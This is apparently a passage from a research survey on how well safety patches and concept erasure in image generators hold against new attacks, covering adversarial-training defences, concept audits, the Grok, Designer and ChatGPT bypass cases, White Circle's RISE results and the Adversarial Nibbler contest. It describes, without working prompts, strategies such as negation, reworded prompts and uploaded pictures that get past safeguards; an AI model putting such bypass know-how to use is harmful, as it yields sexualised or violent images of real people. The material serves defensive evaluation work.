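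Only the model in training receives the shifted numbers, and the target still uses the original c. When Kim and colleagues used the shifted numbers for the target too, the FID rose from 25.2 to 33.1, and the success rate of ordinary I2P prompts rose from 5% to 8%.

RACE reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 80% to 47% for nudity and from 36% to 4% for Van Gogh's style. The reduction was much smaller for violence (79% to 68%) and illegal acts (85% to 80%). One plausible reason is that "violence" covers many kinds of picture that have little in common, so blocking inputs close to that one word still lets an attack produce most of them.

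RACE also damaged other pictures more than AdvUnlearn did. Erasing nudity raised the FID from 18.9 to 25.2. After RACE erased parachutes, a classifier recognised the requested object in only 41% of pictures of other objects, compared with 57% after ESD.

Kim and colleagues tried one change to improve image quality and another to improve resistance to attacks. Penalising large changes to the weights improved the FID slightly, to 24.4, but raised the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, the strongest attack, from 47% to 62%. Erasing three related words as well as "nudity" reduced the success rate only from 47% to 46% and worsened the FID to 31.0.

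### Training on pictures instead of attacks

Two newer defences get their results without any adversarial prompts in training. Both use information about what a finished picture should look like.

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) retrains the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The training prompts are just a few plain words such as "nudity". The model draws a picture, and an image classifier raises the score if the picture is safe and lowers it if it isn't.

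A model could earn that safety score by drawing only fog, so the reward has a second part. In the penguin example, a captioning program might describe the picture as "a penguin beside a wooden hut". Software deletes "penguin", and the reward rises if the picture matches the remaining words. The nudity version also rewards pictures that match a description of a clothed person. When Han and Li used only the safety score, the model still learnt to avoid nudity but followed prompts less well.

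SafePatch is an attempt to avoid damaging the model by leaving it alone. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, attach a separate module, built from a copy of half of the drawing network. At each step,

estimate used = original model's estimate + module's correction.

The correction starts at zero, so attaching an untrained module changes nothing. Training uses unsafe prompts paired with safe pictures. To make each pair, a language model makes the unsafe prompt safe with as few changes as possible, and the original generator draws the new version. Automatic checks and human reviewers discard pictures that are still unsafe or have lost harmless details. For the penguin developer, the prompt "a penguin on an ice floe at sunset" might be paired with a picture of a seal on an ice floe at sunset. The module also receives a short instruction, such as to add clothes. It trains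 on ordinary captioned photos as well, so it learns to leave harmless requests alone.

This largely worked. Across the seven harm categories in I2P, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 27% to 7%. Image quality hardly changed, with an FID of 24.9 compared with 25.2 for the unprotected model. More training pairs gave better protection, which suggests that a developer could keep improving the module as new kinds of unsafe picture appear.

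However, the module adds computation to every picture and leaves the original model fully able to draw forbidden things. That ability matters little if a company keeps the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads a published model can try to remove external safeguards, as Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Acupuncturist*.

### How new were the attacks in the tests?

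The table gives the results for nudity or sexual content. "Before" means the model after ordinary ESD for the first two defences, and the unprotected model for the other two. Each team judged pictures and calculated FID in its own way, so changes within a defence are more informative than differences between defences.

| Defence | What training used | Attack used only for testing | Success before | Success after | FID before and after |
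|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Computed fragments in front of the prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | 73.2% | 21.1% | 18.2, 19.3 |
| RACE | Small shifts in the concept's numbers | PEZ | 8% | 2% | 18.9, 25.2 |
| RACE | As above | P4D | 75% | 49% | As above |
| RACE | As above | UnlearnDiffAtk | 80% | 47% | As above |
| ForceForget | Plain words and scores for pictures | Ring-A-Bell | 100% | 0% | 19.6, 26.7 |
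| ForceForget | As above | MMA | 100% | 0% | As above |
| ForceForget | As above | P4D | 63.2% | 0.4% | As above |
| SafePatch | Unsafe prompts with safe pictures | SneakyPrompt | 55% | 9% | 25.2, 24.9 |
| SafePatch | As above | Ring-A-Bell | 81% | 6% | As above |

PEZ and Ring-A-Bell are black-box attacks. These results are all evidence of some generalisation, because none comes from simply rerunning the attack used in training. How much generalisation they show depends on what the developers knew and how they ran the tests.

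AdvUnlearn's main result of 21.1% is probably somewhat flattering, because UnlearnDiffAtk wasn't a strict held-out test. Zhang and colleagues didn't train against this attack, so they reasonably call it unseen. But they used it to compare versions of their defence, including the choice between the text encoder and the drawing network, and picked the version that did well against it. Most of the team had also helped to invent the attack.

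Three other attacks provide a cleaner test. PEZ and PH2P, which both search for complete prompts, succeeded 3.5% and 5.6% of the time. CCE, which uses textual inversion as Pham and colleagues did, succeeded 39.4% of the time. The gap was even wider for other concepts. For example, after AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk revived it in 2% of attempts and CCE in 28%.

AdvUnlearn's training didn't protect against CCE, which is a little surprising because CCE and the attack used in that training both adjust numbers instead of typing text. But the training attack changes a fragment in front of a known prompt, while CCE searches more freely, learning a whole new "word" from several pictures of the concept.

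RACE was tested against attacks that were harder in one respect. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are adaptive attacks that use the erased model's own calculations, so the attacker needs full access to the model. Attack success rates near 50% mean poor protection, but this attacker is much more capable than a customer who can only enter text prompts.

ForceForget's near-perfect scores come from an easier test. Han and Li used prompts that other researchers had already released (285 from Ring-A-Bell, 1,000 from MMA and 272 from P4D), none of which were written to attack ForceForget. The results for ESD suggest how much this matters. Only 16.5% of the released P4D prompts produced nudity on an ESD model in Han and Li's test, whereas P4D succeeded 75% of the time when Kim and colleagues ran it. The two teams also used different prompts and judging rules, so reuse doesn't explain the whole gap. Still,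 a developer who saw only the 16.5% figure would think ESD was fairly well protected.

The strongest evidence for ForceForget comes from a test with uploaded pictures. Han and Li gave each erased model a picture containing nudity, together with an openly sexual request, and had it redraw the picture. ForceForget gave a safe result 96.4% of the time, although its training had used only text. The other five methods each gave safe results less than 30% of the time. MACE, an earlier erasure method, had stopped 99.9% of the MMA prompts but gave a safe result for only 8.4% of the uploaded pictures.

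When the uploaded picture was harmless, MACE did much better, at 91.0%. So the main problem seems to have been the nudity already in the picture, which MACE's training had done little to stop the model from reproducing. For a product that edits photographs, uploading a nude picture is a clear example of a new attack strategy. ForceForget's result is evidence that a patch can sometimes hold against a new strategy, though its FID rose from 19.6 to 26.7, which indicates lower image quality.

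### Does the erased concept remain in the model?

The failures with uploaded pictures suggest that many methods stop text prompts from producing a concept but leave the generator able to draw it. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested this more directly, using a procedure that other researchers had published in 2024.

To audit the penguin developer's model, an auditor would have the original model draw a penguin, add noise to the picture until it is 60% of the way to pure noise, and give it to the erased model with an empty prompt. The erased model would then remove the noise as usual. If a penguin emerges, the prompt's wording can't be responsible, because the prompt was empty. A classifier then gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the result shows the erased concept.

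Defences designed to resist adversarial prompts did badly. With nudity erased from SDXL, the classifier's confidence was 0.72 for AdvUnlearn and 0.65 for STEREO, two such defences, compared with 0.87 for ordinary ESD. Deng and colleagues attribute this to where such methods make their changes. Many edit the text encoder or the parts of the drawing network that receive text. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the text-receiving parts they usually edit hold only 2.23% of the drawing network's weights.

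The audit is evidence, though not quite proof, that the model has kept its knowledge of the concept. A picture that is only 60% of the way to noise may still contain a faint outline, and a model that was never trained on penguins might turn a black-and-white blob into something a classifier would label a penguin. The audited model should therefore be compared with one trained without the concept, whose score may be well above zero.

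Deng and colleagues' description of the audit's second score, the concept retrieval score, also contradicts itself as written. They define the score as similarity to the original picture but treat a high value as a sign that the concept is gone, so the classifier's confidence is the safer figure to use.

They claim more broadly that robust erasure can block text attacks while the concept's visual features survive. The test that shows both effects most clearly used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one erased concept, golf balls. On newer generators, the defences often failed to block even the text attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 72.4% of the time against AdvUnlearn on SDXL and 85.7% on Flux, compared with the 21.1% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

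This evidence also calls for caution, because Deng and colleagues were promoting a competing method and ran the older defences themselves, using the settings recommended for those defences. Those settings may not suit a newer model. SDXL, for instance, has two text encoders, while AdvUnlearn was designed for a model with one. Even so, a developer can't assume that protection measured on a 2022 generator will carry over to its successors.

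Their own method, AVCE, also changes the parts of the drawing network that handle visual patterns and receive no text directly. On SDXL it lowered the classifier's confidence to 0.21 and held the three text attacks to between 11.8% and 14.6%. Both are large improvements, which supports the idea that erasing the picture itself protects more broadly than cutting its link to words. But the training used signals modelled on the audit, so the audit isn't a held-out test for AVCE. The team also didn't try attacks adapted to AVCE or test whether further training could bring the concept back.

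An attacker who can only type text can't insert a half-noised picture, so the audit matters more for products that accept uploads. Redrawing an uploaded picture works in much the same way, by adding noise and then removing it. The audit also matters for published models, whose users can do whatever they like with the weights.

### The best defence depends on the attack

The erasure methods that do best in one test don't always do best in another, so the methods differ in more than strength. The figures below are success rates for attacks meant to produce nudity or sexual content. Meng and colleagues tested SLD, which steers image generation away from unsafe content, and SafeGen, which retrains the model using pictures. Han and Li tested MACE and RECE, which edit the parts of the network where text enters.

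| Tested by | Defence | One attack | Another attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | SLD | SneakyPrompt, 3% | Ring-A-Bell, 82% |
| Meng and colleagues | SafeGen | SneakyPrompt, 57% | Ring-A-Bell, 24% |
| Han and Li | RECE | Ring-A-Bell, 4.6% | MMA, 26.9% |
| Han and Li | MACE | Ring-A-Bell, 26.9% | MMA, 0.1% |

The order reverses in both pairs. SneakyPrompt succeeded even less often against SLD (3%) than against SafePatch (9%), so a company that tested only that attack would have picked SLD. Yet SLD was useless against Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, which succeeded 81% of the time with no defence. SafePatch's 9% is partly due to errors by the automatic judge, since Meng and colleagues found no unsafe pictures when they checked its output themselves.

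Also in October 2026, Xiahou and colleagues reported a less dramatic version of this on SDXL-Turbo, a fast variant of SDXL. ConceptPrune, which switches off the neurons most closely tied to a concept, had the lowest attack success rate on all three of their nudity tests. Only second and third place differed between tests. Their own method, ConceptACP, came second on I2P and UnlearnDiffAtk, while SAEUron, which suppresses chosen features as the model runs, came second on MMA. The comparison included no defence that used adversarial training, so it doesn't show where AdvUnlearn or RACE would have ranked.

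Changing the concept made more difference. UnlearnDiffAtk prompts succeeded against ConceptPrune 1.4% of the time for nudity but 12.5% for parachutes. Against UCE, a method that edits weights by direct calculation, they succeeded 30.4% of the time for nudity but 5.8% for parachutes, the lowest parachute rate of any method.

A good score on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks. On prompts that weren't adversarial, ConceptACP removed nudity 97.6% of the time and ConceptPrune 71.2%, but ConceptPrune did better on all three safety tests. Part of this reversal could come from how the images were judged, since Xiahou and colleagues warn that classifiers and people sometimes disagree about whether a concept has been removed.

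A low success rate for one attack means that this search, with this much access and this many attempts, rarely got this model to generate the concept. That is useful to know if real users are likely to attack in the same way. But other attacks could succeed more often, and an attacker can choose whichever works best.

Suppose an attacker with full access to a model protected by AdvUnlearn tries all four attacks on every prompt, and each attack succeeds as often as Zhang and colleagues measured for nudity. The combined success rate would be 39.4% if the weaker attacks succeed only on prompts where CCE also does, and 69.7% if no two attacks succeed on the same prompt. Testing with PEZ alone would have suggested 3.5%. CCE can't be used against a service that accepts only typed text, so the combined rate there would be between 21.1% and 30.3%. Attacks outside these four could raise these rates.

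## What happened when companies patched or replaced generators in public use?

Most of the defences described so far protected published models, and the researchers who tested them could count every attempt. Companies that patch a public product rarely say what they changed, and the people who check the patch are usually journalists or security firms with the same access as any other customer. Three cases between 2024 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare the company's claims with what outsiders found.

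### Microsoft Designer

In January 2024, AI-generated nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift went viral on Twitter. The technology news site 404 Media traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members used Designer, Microsoft's image generator, to make pictures of celebrities. Microsoft then added protections, and 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* that the changes had closed the loophole.

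Microsoft didn't explain the changes. A spokesperson said that the company was investigating, described its safety work in general terms (content filtering, monitoring and abuse detection) and warned that people who kept trying to make forbidden pictures could lose access. Microsoft could have blocked the particular wordings that had produced the Swift pictures, or checked every finished picture more strictly. Either fix would fit the statement, so readers can't tell from it how far the fix was likely to generalise.

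The known attacks apparently stopped working, but it isn't clear whether the members of the Telegram channel found new ones, though they had good reason to look. If Microsoft suspended many of their accounts, a lack of new pictures might mean only that fewer people were trying.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also has a public account on his social network, X. In January 2026, after worldwide outrage over sexualised pictures that Grok had made of women and some children, X announced that Grok would no longer generate sexualised images in public posts on X. It also announced further restrictions in places where such content is illegal, but didn't name those places.

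Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine of the agency's reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. According to the full text, published in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 on 27–28 January.

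The reporters mostly made their requests openly. In 31 of the first 45 successful requests, they had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every time, so safeguards that could catch such requests already existed. Grok's safeguards often failed to block even these open requests, so the results are weak evidence of whether a working fix would also have stopped disguised ones.

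The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two batches, but this is weak evidence that xAI made a second fix. The second batch had 12 fewer prompts, so it wasn't an exact repeat of the first, and with samples this small the drop could well be chance. X and xAI didn't answer when Reuters asked what, if anything, they had changed in between. Both batches came after X's announcement, so neither measures how often the same requests worked before the curbs.

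Some of the failures may not have been refusals. Grok failed to produce the requested picture 24 times across the two batches, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. At other times it gave no response, showed a generic error message or drew different people, and Reuters couldn't always establish why. If Grok was malfunctioning more often in late January, it would have looked safer in this test.

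After the curbs, Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualised pictures in such large numbers, but the chatbot still made them. X seems to have restricted one route to the generator and left another open. A user could therefore switch from public posts to the chatbot and reuse a known attack word for word, with no need to devise a new one.

The patch may have had a second gap of this kind, blocking requests to undress women but not men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that a journalist at The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes, and that it did so in the Grok app, in the chatbot on X and on the separate website. But Engadget was unsure whether Grok had stopped undressing women, and one of Reuters' examples was a picture of a woman in a bikini, so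 the difference may not be real.

Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that a think tank analysed content people had made with Grok in mid-January and found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of it. This shows that explicit pictures were still common after the new safeguards, but the share isn't an attack success rate, because it depends on what users chose to ask for and leaves out requests that Grok refused.

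### ChatGPT

Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT in the first half of 2026. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes the first. The company discovered on 1 January that it could get ChatGPT to produce sexualised pictures of fictitious and real people. It told OpenAI on 28 January and published its finding on 19 February.

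The second began with a widely shared prompt that people had been using to get funny pictures. When Mindgard altered it slightly, ChatGPT produced gory and sexualised pictures. The prompt was implicitly adversarial, since it didn't specify what the pictures should show and looked harmless. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called it "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction".

Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May. The BBC's June report, which MyJoyOnline reprinted, includes claims from both companies and what BBC journalists saw themselves. Another copy, Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, has a caption that gives a detail about when Mindgard made one of the pictures.

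| Stage | Mindgard's claim | What the BBC saw | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in May | OpenAI seemed to try to block the prompt, but the block was easy to get round | How Mindgard prompted ChatGPT, and some of the pictures | An automated reply, according to Mindgard |
| After the BBC contacted OpenAI | Further small changes to the prompt still produced concerning content | A picture that Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt, according to the caption | It had added safeguards against "this type of prompt" |
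| Earlier fix for nude deepfakes | Another method still worked | A new picture that Mindgard made with that method | It had fixed the problem |

If Mindgard is right, both fixes for the altered prompt failed against reworded attacks, a kind of new attack that the better research filters handled well. The deepfake fix may have failed against a less familiar kind of attack, but this is unclear because neither Mindgard nor the BBC disclosed how much the other method differed from the original.

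The BBC's evidence shows only that forbidden pictures were still possible after the patches, not how common they were. Suppose the original prompt produced a forbidden picture half the time and the patched generator does so one time in a hundred. A tester who makes 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture, even though the patch removed 98% of the failures. Mindgard has a business reason to keep trying until something works, and the BBC did not report the number of attempts.

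OpenAI's description of its response suggests that it focused on the prompt. The BBC understood that the company was also rolling out measures to discourage the model from generating images from it. When a prompt leaves the subject open, a better check on the finished picture would probably generalise further than a fix aimed at that prompt. OpenAI may have improved that check too, but it hasn't said so.

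Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating AI models who had no part in Mindgard's work, told the BBC that ways around safeguards become more sophisticated as the safeguards improve. That may be true in general, but it doesn't fit very well with Mindgard's account, in which small changes to the prompt were enough each time.

### Patches that work attract less attention

Failed patches are much more likely than successful ones to become news. Suppose that companies make 100 patches, ten of which fail, and that journalists write about eight of the failures and two of the successes. Patches would fail in 80% of the stories but only 10% of all cases. The Grok and ChatGPT cases can therefore show that a patch may fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often patches fail.

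Some of the best evidence that patches have worked comes from people trying to break the products. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI security company White Circle, tried a number of existing attacks on current commercial generators. They report that companies have often patched their generators against the handwritten prompts that used to succeed.

The White Circle team's reruns mostly failed. Three published methods, including SneakyPrompt, performed about as well as reported on the models they were designed for, but produced no confirmed violations on DALL·E 3, an OpenAI generator from 2023. The team also tried 2,048 adversarial prompts from the DREAM project, written against an early Stable Diffusion model with filters. An automatic judge found that 0.8% of these prompts produced forbidden pictures on DALL·E 3 and none did on GPT-Image-2, a 2026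 OpenAI model.

Patches don't explain all of this. The DREAM prompts came from attacks on a different generator, so some would have failed on DALL·E 3 from the start. Some of the high success rates in earlier research were also inflated. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran an attack called RPG-RT on DALL·E 3, the nudity detector NudeNet counted 17 of the attack's 33 prompts as successes. A judge that they had checked against human reviewers found only three forbidden pictures in 990 attempts, so at most three of the prompts had worked. The attack had used NudeNet's scores to improve its prompts and had partly learnt to fool the detector.

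NudeNet also misses real nudity. On DALL·E 3, it detected only 8% of the pictures that human reviewers had marked as explicit nudity. Zhang and colleagues used the same detector to score DiSCO on much older generators. A company that used it to test a current product could easily conclude that a patch had worked when the detector had only failed to spot the nudity.

The White Circle team also ran a more controlled test on FLUX.2, an openly published generator, after adding OpenAI's moderation filter to it. They trained two attack programs with the filter at a permissive setting, then made the filter much stricter without changing the generator. The programs' success rates fell from 13.0% and 8.3% to zero. Kharlapenko and colleagues' own attack, which searched for new strategies, reached 2.87% in small runs on their test generator. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the first two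 count single pictures and the third allows three pictures per prompt. Still, the stricter filter stopped the attacks that had worked at the permissive setting, but didn't stop a search for different ones. A filter this strict would presumably also block many harmless pictures.

### Successive versions of Stable Diffusion

Companies also sometimes replace the whole generator. The new version usually has different training data and a different design, so it may fix weaknesses that no patch had addressed, but it may also introduce new ones.

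*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared Stable Diffusion versions 1.5 (October 2022), 2.1 (December 2022) and SDXL (July 2023). The researchers collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political pictures, and ran each prompt ten times on every version. The same automatic safety checker judged all 40,020 pictures.

| Version | Average share of unsafe pictures |
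|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14.4% |
| SDXL | 11.3% |

The share fell by 46% over nine months. Wu and colleagues attribute version 2.1's improvement to the removal of some adult pictures from the training data. SDXL's developer didn't publish details of the model's training data, so the suggestion that it was filtered in a similar way is a guess.

Removing training pictures gave only partial protection against open and indirect requests, even though a model can't easily draw what it has rarely seen. Version 2.1 drew fewer sexual pictures for openly sexual prompts, but it could still draw nude women when a prompt asked for certain artistic styles. SDXL handled such prompts better in the examples that Wu and colleagues examined closely. However, they chose those examples from prompts on which SDXL had improved, so the examples don't show how often it did.

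The choice of prompts probably also exaggerates the overall improvement a little. Wu and colleagues selected 400 of the 1,334 prompts from those whose earlier pictures a filter had already flagged. If an early version of Stable Diffusion made those pictures, later versions were tested on prompts that it was known to fail, and even an equally unsafe version would probably not fail on all of them. But unsafe scores generally fell on the other three prompt collections too, so selection can't explain the whole drop.

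This study shows that each replacement was safer when users typed much the same things as before, which is valuable in a product that millions of people use innocently. But nobody in the study adapted an attack to the newer versions. Gender bias also got worse in SDXL, which drew people of only one gender for eight of ten occupations, compared with two of ten for version 1.5.

### White Circle's results for newer generators

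In White Circle's tests, the attacker can adapt. The company's program, RISE, automatically searches for strategies that get forbidden pictures from a particular generator, then writes more prompts using the most successful ones. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of three pictures shows explicit nudity. This gives higher success rates than judging one picture would. For the three generators in the original study, members of the research team confirmed the pictures.

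White Circle also tested newer models that OpenAI and Google released after that study. The figures for these models come from *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, in which the entertainment site EURweb summarizes another outlet's report, so they are a little less trustworthy than the rest.

| Company | Generator | Attack success rate for nudity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DALL·E 3 | 13.3% |
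| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |
| Google | Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% |
| Google | Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |

GPT-Image-2 resisted attacks far better than DALL·E 3, but each company's latest release was more than twice as easy to attack as the one before it. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss report based on Ars Technica coverage, also says White Circle found both new generators much easier to get past.

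White Circle hasn't identified the cause, but Watson reports two guesses from the company. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, and developers may have put capability ahead of safeguards. The first guess fits the earlier example of a generator capable enough to draw a penguin from a riddle.

The attacker may also have improved. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that strategies from one run can help a later search on another generator. If White Circle started its tests of the newer models with what it had learnt from the older ones, the success rate could rise even if the generators were no weaker. The comparison would also be unfair if the moderation settings differed. OpenAI lets customers of its GPT-Image models choose a much more permissive moderation level, and the 3.3% is for the stricter default.

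An attacker's success depends a lot on practice, even against a single generator. In the first stage, while RISE was still searching for strategies, its confirmed success rate was 5.2% on DALL·E 3, 5.7% on Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% on GPT-Image-2. The higher rates in the table come from the second stage, when it used the best strategies it had found. A developer who measured only the first stage would underestimate what a persistent user could do later.

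The samples are fairly small. The second stage had a budget of 1,500 pictures per generator, enough for at most 500 prompts at three pictures each, so the 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 represents at most about 16 successes. The pictures were also hard to judge. On DALL·E 3, the automatic judge counted 24.4% of prompts as successes, but the reviewers confirmed only 13.3%. For nudity, agreement among the reviewers scored between 0.46 and 0.57, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

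White Circle also has an interest in the result. Its founder, Denis Shilov, argues in Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) that governments should require independent safety tests, which would presumably bring work to companies like his. That's a reason to want a replication, but not to dismiss the figures. White Circle says it has shared its results with some AI companies and will publish its code, though Kharlapenko and colleagues are withholding the successful strategies and prompts.

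For other kinds of picture, the newer generators didn't always do better than DALL·E 3. In all but one case, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied the success rate the automatic judge measured in each category by the share of its detections that people had confirmed in a sample.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
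| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 looks four times as safe as DALL·E 3 for nudity but twelve times as bad for self-injury. The self-injury and violence comparisons aren't quite fair, because a different language model wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3. Human reviewers also agreed less about these categories than about nudity. Even so, resisting one kind of attack doesn't necessarily make a replacement safer overall.

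### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's published tests are more favourable. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test with 3,112 prompts that the company wrote to produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI ran them all through the generator, then worked out which pictures its safeguards would have stopped. An automatic grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 pictures broke the rules.

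The check on pictures caught 87.3% of the forbidden pictures, and the check on prompts caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, leaving 27 forbidden pictures, or 0.87% of all attempts. If the two checks' errors had been unrelated, about 20 would have got through. The errors therefore overlapped only somewhat, and having both checks was clearly worthwhile.

OpenAI also tested the "thinking" version, which it trained to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. Before any filtering, only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary version. But the two checks together caught just 87.5% of these, so the final rate was 0.84%, almost the same as before. The extra training seems to have helped mostly with requests the filters would have stopped anyway.

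When OpenAI tested the ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, it also retested the older system, Images 2.0. The older system's rate was 1.64%, nearly double the 0.87% in its own card, probably because the prompts or the grading had changed. Flare, one of the new models, did slightly better than Images 2.0 on the same test, at 1.41%, but would have looked worse if compared with the 0.87% published earlier.

OpenAI's results for sexual content seem to contradict White Circle's. OpenAI found that forbidden pictures got through for 2.07% of prompts with Images 2.0 but only 1.04% with Flare. White Circle found that the rate rose from 3.3% with GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% with Flare.

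Neither comparison is precise. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sexual prompts, but all its percentages for that category would fit a set of 193. That would mean four failures for Images 2.0 and two for Flare, too few to show a real difference. White Circle used OpenAI's public programming interface, which may have different safeguards from those in OpenAI's test.

Both results could still be right. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while White Circle's program searched for whatever worked on each generator. A new model could easily be better at resisting the kinds of attack its developer thought to test and worse at resisting others. The two results are what one would expect if OpenAI's improvements didn't generalise well, but the tests differ in too many ways to establish that.

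A more direct check would be to test the new version on the prompts that outsiders had used to break earlier versions, along with fresh variations, and report the results. OpenAI says it has retrained its safety model to address feedback it has collected, and that its test includes some attempts to get round the safeguards. But neither card has a separate result for attacks that outsiders had reported. Customers can't tell from the cards whether ChatGPT Images 2.5 still resists the prompt that Mindgard reported in May, or versions of it with the small changes that Mindgard said were enough to make it work again.

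## What do crowds of testers find that fixed prompt sets miss?

A developer's own test prompts can cover only the attacks its staff have thought of or heard about. One way to find others is to let the public attack the generator. Adversarial Nibbler, the contest that asked people for implicitly adversarial prompts, did this in 2023. Researchers have since repeated its method in other countries and tried to automate it.

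### How the contest worked

The first round ran from 1 July to 10 October 2023 on Dynabench, a website where people write examples to make AI models fail. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four variants of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the generators' names. Participants who saw a harmful picture could select it and record the kind of attack, a more direct description of the picture, the type of harm, and any group of people the picture targeted.

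The site recorded every prompt, including those that led to no submission. Quaye and colleagues report that 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. Participants tried 12,087 different prompts, and about 1,240 of these, roughly one in ten, led to a submission, for a total of 1,518 pairs of a prompt and a picture. That proportion isn't an attack success rate, because participants chose which pictures to submit and professional raters had yet to check them.

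Five raters from a pool of 14, all trained in safety work, judged each pair of prompt and picture. To check the raters, the organisers mixed in some pairs with known answers. The raters gave the expected answer for 92% of the pictures and 82% of the prompts.

Participants earned a fifth of a point for each rater who judged their prompt safe and their picture unsafe. The organisers then multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score. Participants with almost no near-duplicates among their prompts, measured by how many characters differed, gained 0.5 towards that score. Those who used the most kinds of attack gained only 0.05.

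This encouraged people to write many different sentences but did little to encourage new strategies. In the penguin example, a participant could still earn the larger bonus by describing the same stout flightless seabird in fifty unrelated sentences, all of which would be reworded attacks.

### Strategies missing from the organisers' list

The contest's form listed several kinds of attack, such as coded language and harmless things that look like forbidden ones, but participants chose "no concrete attack" or "other" for 56% of submissions. When Quaye and colleagues read the participants' explanations, they found two groups of strategies that weren't on the form.

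The first was word play, which included descriptions without trigger words, vague phrases and negation. Negation works because image generators often ignore words such as "no" and "without", so a request for an Antarctic beach without penguins may well produce penguins. A filter that interprets a negated prompt correctly will pass it, because the request is harmless as written. Improving the filter's interpretation therefore won't stop this attack if the image generator still ignores negation.

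The second group relied on gaps in what the generators had learned about religion, culture and history. Some prompts led to pictures of people breaking the rules of their faith. Others used phrases that sound harmless to most people but have a particular meaning in one culture.

A fixed prompt set built from the organisers' original list could have missed both groups. But most of the 56% comes from "no concrete attack", which participants could choose when they had no idea why the generator had failed, so the figure doesn't show that more than half of the submissions used new strategies. Descriptions without trigger words also overlap with a strategy already on the list. The companies behind the generators may have known about negation for years, in which case it was new only to the organisers.

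Participants and raters disagreed about which strategies the submissions used. Participants said that 164 submissions combined safe ideas in an unsafe way, but three or more raters agreed on only one. Participants labeled 147 submissions as coded language, while at least three raters gave that label to 336. Counting the new strategies a crowd has found therefore requires people to agree first on what the strategies are.

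### The filters often missed these prompts

Quaye and colleagues ran the submissions through five private text classifiers and seven private image classifiers. Human raters judged 47.6% of the prompts unsafe. The text classifiers passed about 69% of those unsafe prompts, which amounts to 32.8% of all submissions.

The picture classifiers did much better. Their misses made up 9.9% of all submissions, or about 14% of the pictures that raters judged unsafe. They caught 99.5% of the unsafe pictures that at least two raters had labelled sexual, but only 58.8% of those labelled violent. The organisers suggest that implicitly adversarial prompts may produce pictures that differ too much from the classifiers' training examples or whose harm is subtler.

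The text classifiers would also have been a bad guide to which prompts to block. Raters judged the picture unsafe in 74% of submissions whose prompts the classifiers passed, but in only 60% of those whose prompts the classifiers flagged.

The contest asked for prompts that seem harmless, so text classifiers were bound to do badly. These results don't measure how often the classifiers fail on ordinary requests.

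Blocking a list of words drawn from the contest wouldn't help much. The words most strongly associated with sexual pictures included artists' names and ordinary art terms such as "illustration" and "light". Blocking those words would make an image generator almost useless to artists.

### Testers in other countries noticed other harms

The first round drew a narrow group of participants. An estimated 57.5% were in North America, and nobody in Africa used the page for writing prompts. One enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied about 37% of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a sample of this person's submissions. This keeps one person's habits from dominating the averages, but it can't replace the prompts that other people would have written.

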